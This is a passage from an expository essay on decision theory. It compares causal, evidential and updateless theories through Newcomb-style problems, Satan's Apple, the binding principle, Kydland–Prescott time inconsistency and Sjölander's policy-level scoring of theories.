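For the player who takes part, the game looks less fair. A CDT player who defects gets 6, but a TDT player who defects gets only 1, because the other two would also defect. So the same behaviour earns different amounts depending on the decision procedure behind it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from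 her own copy, but they admit that they don't know how to translate games from one theory to another in this way in general.

In the three-player game, this comparison favours TDT, because a TDT player among TDT players gets 5 while a CDT player among CDT players gets 1. That is a reasonable reply about which theory performs better, but it doesn't answer the charge that TDT is unstable. An agent who can rewrite herself cares how she will do in the game she is about to play, and she gets more in that game by abandoning TDT. Calling the game unfair limits the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make for FDT, but she still has a reason to change.

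Schwarz objects that the notion of fairness is tailored to FDT. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. A follower of EDT can say that an outcome depends on her behaviour whenever her behaviour is evidence for it, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. Each side can define fairness so that its own theory does well. Demski avoids the word "fair" and considers only one-player games that can be drawn as trees, where updateless choice is best as judged by the prior. That covers counterfactual mugging, if we treat Omega as part of the game and not as a player, but leaves out the game with Omega's programs.

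The programs might do better if they were updateless themselves. In the calculation above, they take the submitted code as given and choose the best response to it. An updateless program would instead choose a rule for responding to any code the designer might submit. One such rule is to cooperate only if the third player will cooperate. A designer who knows that both programs follow this rule gets 1 from submitting a CDT player and 5 from submitting one that cooperates. She therefore submits a player that cooperates, and the programs get 5 instead of 2.5.

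But the designer can plan in the same way. If she is going to submit a CDT player whatever rule the programs adopt, their rule earns them only 1, and they would do better to cooperate and get 2.5. Each side wants the other to take its policy as fixed and adapt to it. People in the discussion called this the problem of who moves first and left it open. Ranking whole policies doesn't solve it, because each side's best policy depends on which policy the other has already chosen.

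## Is a mismatch a fault in a theory at all?

None of the theories discussed so far is stable in every problem. Before she plays against Omega's two programs, even a follower of timeless decision theory has reason to turn herself into an agent who defects. But a theory could give its followers a reason to abandon it and still be right about which acts are rational. Critics who argue that CDT is false because it is unstable therefore need a premise that connects the two.

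### From instability to falsehood

In an online discussion of CDT, one participant supplied the missing steps, using a distinction from ethics. A *criterion of rightness* is a standard that determines which acts are right or rational. A *decision procedure* is a method for choosing acts. Someone can accept utilitarianism as a criterion without thinking that people should reason like utilitarians whenever they choose. The argument against CDT then goes as follows:

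1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use CDT as their decision procedure can expect to do worse than agents who use some other procedure.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure gives them the highest expected value over their lifetimes.
3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, the theory is false as a criterion.
5. So CDT is false as a criterion.

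The participant called the fourth step "No Self-Effacement". A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, its followers should decide in some other way. Without this step, the argument shows only that CDT is a bad method.

As it stands, the principle would refute every theory, since a mind reader could always pay people to give up the theory. Limiting it to fair problems would only bring back the dispute over what counts as fair.

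The first two steps are also ambiguous, because the theories disagree about how to calculate expected value. By CDT's standard, the best procedure to adopt is son-of-CDT, which still takes two boxes if the forecast came before the change. A defender of FDT in the discussion called this the worst of both worlds, because son-of-CDT earns less than FDT and sometimes requires acts that make things worse, which CDT was supposed to rule out. But a causalist will not agree that it earns less, because she holds old forecasts fixed when she compares procedures.

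The defender of FDT suggested comparing actual average winnings instead. The other participant replied that someone who accepts a bad gamble and gets lucky hasn't chosen well. Averaging over many people would remove the luck, but someone would first have to decide which people to compare.

### Don't make things worse

The same participant contrasted No Self-Effacement with a principle called "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it is not rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. This principle is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, and it is part of what attracts people to CDT.

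The two principles conflict in counterfactual mugging. Before the forecast and the toss, a follower of CDT can rationally commit herself to paying Omega. No Self-Effacement implies that a procedure she can rationally commit herself to produces only rational acts, so it is rational to pay after heads. But paying after heads loses $100 and gains nothing, so Don't Make Things Worse implies that it is irrational. Anyone who agrees that the commitment is rational must therefore give up one of the two principles. Followers of CDT and EDT both face this choice, and supporters of updateless theories give up Don't Make Things Worse.

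The participant preferred to give up No Self-Effacement and explained why with a variant of the bomb case. Setting off a bomb in plain view seemed deeply irrational, but taking a pill beforehand that would make you set it off seemed sensible if it greatly improved your chance of a million dollars. On this view, there is nothing odd about rationally committing yourself to a later irrational act.

Another participant answered that the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse is less precise than this defence requires. "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds just as obvious, yet a person who has followed CDT's advice about commitments will take such decisions. So the intuition doesn't fully support CDT. The other participant replied that the intuition about acts is strong, while the one about commitments is negligible. Neither had any further grounds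 to offer.

A third participant pointed out that setting off the bomb makes things worse from the agent's present perspective but better from her earlier one, and that this needs explaining. The proposed explanation was that she used to care about both branches but, after seeing the bomb, cares only about the one she is in. The participant thought this made the case less decisive as support for updateless choice. People ordinarily stop caring about outcomes they have ruled out, and it is unclear that they are wrong to.

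In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that a self-effacing theory need not be false. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. A theory of rationality can imply both without contradiction. Parfit thought a theory could even imply that people should come to believe some other theory, and still be true.

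A critic of CDT can accept Parfit's example and deny that Newcomb's problem resembles it. The drugged man benefits from being irrational in general, not from any particular thing he does while raving. In Newcomb's problem the predictor pays for one specific act, so the critic thinks it is odd to call that act irrational. A causalist will answer that the predictor pays for the forecast of the act, and that by 8:00 all the act itself does is cost the agent $1,000.

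Whether CDT is self-effacing also depends on what the agent is choosing, because CDT can recommend different procedures even for the same game. A follower of CDT who is designing two identical agents to play a prisoner's dilemma, and wants both to do well, should make them cooperate. But if she were one of the two agents and could change only herself, she should commit to defecting.

### The Binding Principle

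Another defence of CDT is that its followers do sometimes fare badly, but the fault lies in their inability to bind themselves. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003; final version 2004) bases this defence on a case called Satan's Apple.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within a fixed period. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Suppose she is sure her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the others. If she will take infinitely many of the others, refusing this piece won't save her, and if she will take only finitely many, taking it won't get her expelled. Either way she is better off taking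 it, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would gladly have bound herself to stop after the first hundred.

No predictor is involved, and Eve's values and memory don't change. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help her unless she could bind herself, because after the millionth piece she would have a good reason to take one more.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about her welfare. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Each adviser reasons well, but their combined recommendations get her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that a sequence of individually rational choices can be irrational.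 They think a rule about whole sequences could not motivate anyone, because people only ever face individual decisions.

The adviser example also shows where EDT differs from CDT. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, and a follower of EDT would count that as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who describe themselves as causal decision theorists, do not count it as a reason.

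If they are right, a sure loss of money does not prove that someone's preferences are defective. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* applies this to money-pump arguments, in which someone is judged irrational because she would accept a series of trades that leaves her poorer. Eve can be exploited in this way, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. If no remedy, such as binding, explains her loss away, money-pump arguments are invalid. The two-box sale, in which a follower of CDT pays $0.20 to cancel a purchase, would then be weaker evidence against CDT.

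Meacham turned the defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then argued that the rule is false, by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT.

That defence concerned Death in Damascus, where whichever city the man leans towards looks worse. The instability goes away if he can let a coin decide, and if Death can't predict how the coin will land, the man's chance of survival rises to one half. Some defenders inferred that the original case was no problem for CDT, since it arises only for people who have no coin. Meacham objects that a man with a coin faces a different decision problem. A coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice because an omniscient agent would not have needed it. He thinks the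 same is true of binding, so a defender who replies that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is only describing a different situation.

He also describes a case, which he credits to Reed Richter, where a follower of CDT loses time because he cannot bind himself. A man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. Whenever he has walked far enough towards one city to expect Death there, he turns round. He can foresee that he will spend four hours wandering, thirsty and tired, before he hurries to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and go straight there.

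Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, then that result is not a mark against any particular rule. But this does not excuse CDT or EDT, because he can describe a rule that avoids these results. Under "cohesive decision theory", an agent performs the act that she would have wanted to bind herself to. She ranks each comprehensive strategy *S* by

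CoEU(S) = Σᵢ c₀(wᵢ : S) · u₀(wᵢ)

where the wᵢ are the possible ways the world could be, c₀ gives her initial probabilities on the supposition that she follows S, and u₀ gives her initial values. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in her present situation. The supposition can be causal or evidential. This is updateless choice under another name, reached through the literature on binding.

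One objection is that she should do what is reasonable by her current probabilities, not by those she started with. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected value by her current probabilities, the objection assumes the theory in dispute. He acknowledges that the rule has counterintuitive results of its own. It recommends leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and full. It also recommends that the drinker who doubts his resolve go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though he will probably drink once he is there.

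### Commitment as part of the game

Economists have known about mismatches of this kind for decades, and most do not conclude that the theory of rational choice is at fault. Their standard example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). According to the background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize, Kydland and Prescott's key insight was that many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates, have this problem.

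In their main case, unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher or lower than people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here x is actual inflation, xᵉ is expected inflation, u* is the "natural" rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can reduce unemployment by producing more inflation than people expect. But people know how the government chooses, so on average they expect the inflation they get.

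Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1, u* is 5%, and everyone agrees to measure social loss by x² + 8u. The government then minimises the loss by choosing 4% inflation, whatever people expect.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0% | Loss of 40 (unemployment 5%) | Loss of 72 (unemployment 9%) |
| Government chooses 4% | Loss of 24 (unemployment 1%) | Loss of 56 (unemployment 5%) |

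In each column, 4% inflation is better by 16. But if people forecast correctly, the only possible results are the top left and bottom right cells, and the government ends up with a loss of 56 when it could have had a loss of only 40. This is Newcomb's problem with the public as the predictor. A government that could bind itself before people form their expectations would choose 0%.

Kydland and Prescott also give a general condition for the mismatch. Let π₂ be a later policy, x₁ what the public does beforehand, and S the social objective. When the time comes to choose π₂, the government takes x₁ as given. If it chose π₂ in advance, it would also take into account

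(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (the total effect of x₁ on S)

The two choices agree only if this product is zero, which happens when the public does not respond to the policy it foresees or when its response does not affect the objective.

They call a policy "consistent" if it is best at each point given what has already happened. In their terms, the follower of CDT who takes two boxes is consistent, and the plan to take one is optimal but inconsistent. They say it is hard to fault a policymaker who acts consistently. The policymaker isn't short-sighted, and the loss arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect people's expectations now. They propose replacing discretion with rules.

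The loss does not require changing values or conflicting interests. Kydland and Prescott assume a fixed objective that everybody shares. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that their result holds even in a society of identical households.

In another of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but if houses stood there, it would build expensive dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. If they were sure of being refused dams, they would not build, and the government would never have to refuse. The result would then depend on what the government would do in a situation that never arises. Payoffs can therefore depend on counterfactual choices outside thought experiments about Omega, although people here are forecasting a policy rather than reading a mind.

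Economists treat the power to commit as part of the description of a game. A player who can sign a binding contract is playing a different game from one who can't, and the same theory of rationality gives different answers for each. *Who Are I* (2021) applies this to a single person whose criteria for decisions change over time. If she foresees the problem and no commitment device is available or useful, the rational course is an equilibrium among her successive selves, in which each does the best it can given what the others will do.

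Game theorists can go further and divide the person into several agents. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) describes a perspective from which an agent, by definition, acts only once, so someone who makes several decisions becomes several "incarnations". Dynamic consistency is then trivial, because no incarnation has to carry out a plan of its own. This removes the mismatch by definition, but the first incarnation would still give something up to control the later ones.

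Meacham and the economists agree that giving a player a way to bind herself creates a different decision problem, but they draw opposite conclusions. The economists conclude that what she would do with a commitment device is no standard for judging what she does without one. Meacham concludes that her success with the device can't excuse her failure without it. The economists' view is natural if the theory is meant to predict what rational players will do. But when the theory itself is in question, as it is in decision theory, they would still have to explain why a rational player can't simply do what she planned.

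### Carrying out a plan without being bound

Some philosophers think she can. McClennen's resolute agent, for instance, sticks to a plan once she has adopted it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that McClennen saw this as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. The same paper asks why the later selves should cooperate. Game theory already has a solution, sophisticated choice, that requires no cooperation and is credible because no self would gain by departing from it.

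A theorem in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) concerns two parties who first decide whether to accept a contract and then whether to perform it. If others know that an agent breaks contracts, they won't make one with her. So if she does better by keeping the contract than by having none, "comply" is her only optimal plan. A resolute agent carries out that plan and so gets the benefit of the contract. The theorem rules out strong forms of exploitation, but courts or other institutions may still be needed to make full compliance rational when partial compliance would benefit an agent more.

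Resolute agents carry out their plans by definition, so the theorem does not settle the philosophical dispute over whether doing so is rational. It shows that such agents prosper, which defenders of CDT have never disputed. Their objection is that performing the contract is not rational once the other side has performed and nothing more depends on it.

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier offered a test for when a mismatch is a fault. He held that an agent should carry out a plan if she can still expect to do better by continuing with it than she would have expected if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise usually passes this test, since nobody would have helped her without the promise. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because she would have done better not to make it.

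Gauthier's test supports carrying out the plan in some of the games described earlier but not in others. An agent who planned to take one box in Newcomb's problem should do so, because she can expect $1,000,000 and could have expected only $1,000 without the plan. In the game with visible money, giving up $100 leaves her with $900, whereas she would otherwise have found the room empty. But paying Omega after heads would leave an agent $100 worse off than if she had never planned to pay, so she refuses, although before the toss she would have bound herself to pay. Gauthier's agents abandon a good plan when carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted it, so the mismatch remains in those cases.

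Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that even a causal decision theorist should take one box. He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers to pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention.

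Spohn replies that this assumes you will decide at noon, whereas the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. An early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The best early decision, judged by its effects, is to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the forecast and her act, the best decision is to take one box. This does not commit him to EDT's verdict on smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees that people with the desire may as well smoke. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer, because then a rational person would avoid having the desire.

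The difficulty, which Spohn acknowledges, is that in Newcomb's problem the agent usually learns of the game when she is already standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and merely discovers this when she deliberates. He points out that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. But a commitment that she never made and won't reconsider looks a lot like the binding Schwarz described, where the agent no longer decides anything at 8:00. If she does reconsider, CDT recommends taking both boxes.

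### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Critics of CDT often ask why its followers aren't rich if they are so rational, a question that gave Lewis the title of a 1981 paper. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the usual answer, which is that irrational people get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn accepted this for decades before deciding that it was self-pitying and wrong. Meacham objects that the answer shows only that causalists are consistent. An evidentialist will say that if a predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is rational.

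Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that followers of EDT end up just as poor when both boxes are transparent. If the Binding Principle were true, evidentialists could dismiss this, because they avoid this poverty if they can bind themselves before looking. A follower of CDT can't give the same reply when the forecast was made before she was born. So a principle that causal decision theorists proposed to defend standard theory would strengthen one of the main arguments for EDT.

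Meacham thinks the question has force only against a theory whose ideal followers can expect in advance that one act will generally leave them richer, but will still choose another. Understood this way, the question is a charge of mismatch, and each theory is judged by its own standards. But most people who ask it want to compare different people's winnings, which requires a standard of comparison.

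Arvid Sjölander proposes one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He imagines a policymaker who can influence how people decide, for example through education, and wants to know which theory to promote. The score of a theory d is

E(U(d))

which is the average payoff if everyone in the population were made to follow d. The familiar formulas for EDT and CDT can't serve as the score, he argues, because they rank acts and not theories, and because a fair comparison must apply the same measure to every theory.

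Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT under two assumptions. Agents must have accurate models of the facts that their theory requires, and the theory they follow must affect their payoff only through their acts. The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may detect which theory the agent follows, for instance through body language or brain activity.

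Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Followers of CDT gain x by taking both boxes and lose zΔ through the forecast, so CDT scores higher if

Δ < x/z

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and teaching everyone CDT gains them $1,000 each. If the predictor can detect the theory with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and teaching everyone EDT gains them $979,000 each. A follower of CDT would also pay up to $979,000 at 7:00 to control her choice at 8:00. The amounts are the same because she and the policymaker both ask what her way of deciding will cause.

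The winner therefore depends on what one compares:

| Standard of comparison | Predictor detects the theory | Predictor uses only age, sex and education |
|---|---|---|
| The two acts, with the contents of the box held fixed | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Average winnings of people who perform each act | One box | One box, if these facts predict choices well enough |
| Average winnings if everyone were taught each theory | EDT, so one box | CDT, so two boxes |

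Sjölander's score makes the comparison precise but not neutral, because it measures the causal effect of a theory. An evidentialist could prefer to compare the average winnings of people who already follow each theory. If education influences both which theory people follow and what the predictor expects, followers of EDT may be richer even though teaching EDT to others would not make them richer.

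A causalist can also accept the score and deny that it has any bearing on which theory is true. Teaching people a falsehood sometimes makes them better off, and a policymaker might have good reason to do it. Inferring that the highest-scoring theory is correct would again require No Self-Effacement, or something like it.

### A fault that every theory shares

Even if every theory shows a mismatch somewhere, Meacham's weaker principle would excuse a theory only in problems where every rule fails. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, an updateless agent does what she would have bound herself to do, so the principle doesn't excuse CDT or EDT there. A defender might refuse to count updateless theories as serious candidates because their followers knowingly make things worse. But that defense relies on Don't Make Things Worse, and the number of theories that share the mismatch is irrelevant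 to it.

CDT shows a mismatch in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but not in Newcomb Coin Toss, and the reverse is true of EDT, so neither theory's failures include all of the other's. The number of failures is not meaningful without some way of weighting them, since people can invent new problems indefinitely.

Weighting problems by how often people meet them would probably favour EDT over CDT. Lenders, employers and voters often try to forecast what people will do, and they reward those they expect to keep their word. Hardly anyone meets a light that depends on both a coin toss and a forecast of their own choice. But people also have ordinary causal reasons to do as they planned, because breaking their word would damage their reputations, so many everyday forecasting cases produce no mismatch in CDT either.

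A count would also give CDT's costly mismatch in Newcomb's problem the same weight as its harmless one in Schwarz's version of Newcomb insurance with a coin. Costs are no more reliable as a measure, because they depend on prizes the problem's inventor picks. In Weatherson's signalling game, changing one prize moved the mismatch from EDT to Gallow's version of CDT.

The cause of a mismatch may matter more than how often it occurs. Followers of EDT abandon their plans only after learning something, and changing one's mind in response to new information is not obviously a fault. A follower of CDT can abandon her plan merely because she can no longer influence the forecast. Whether this justifies the change depends on whether a rational agent should base her choice only on what she can still affect, which CDT's critics dispute.
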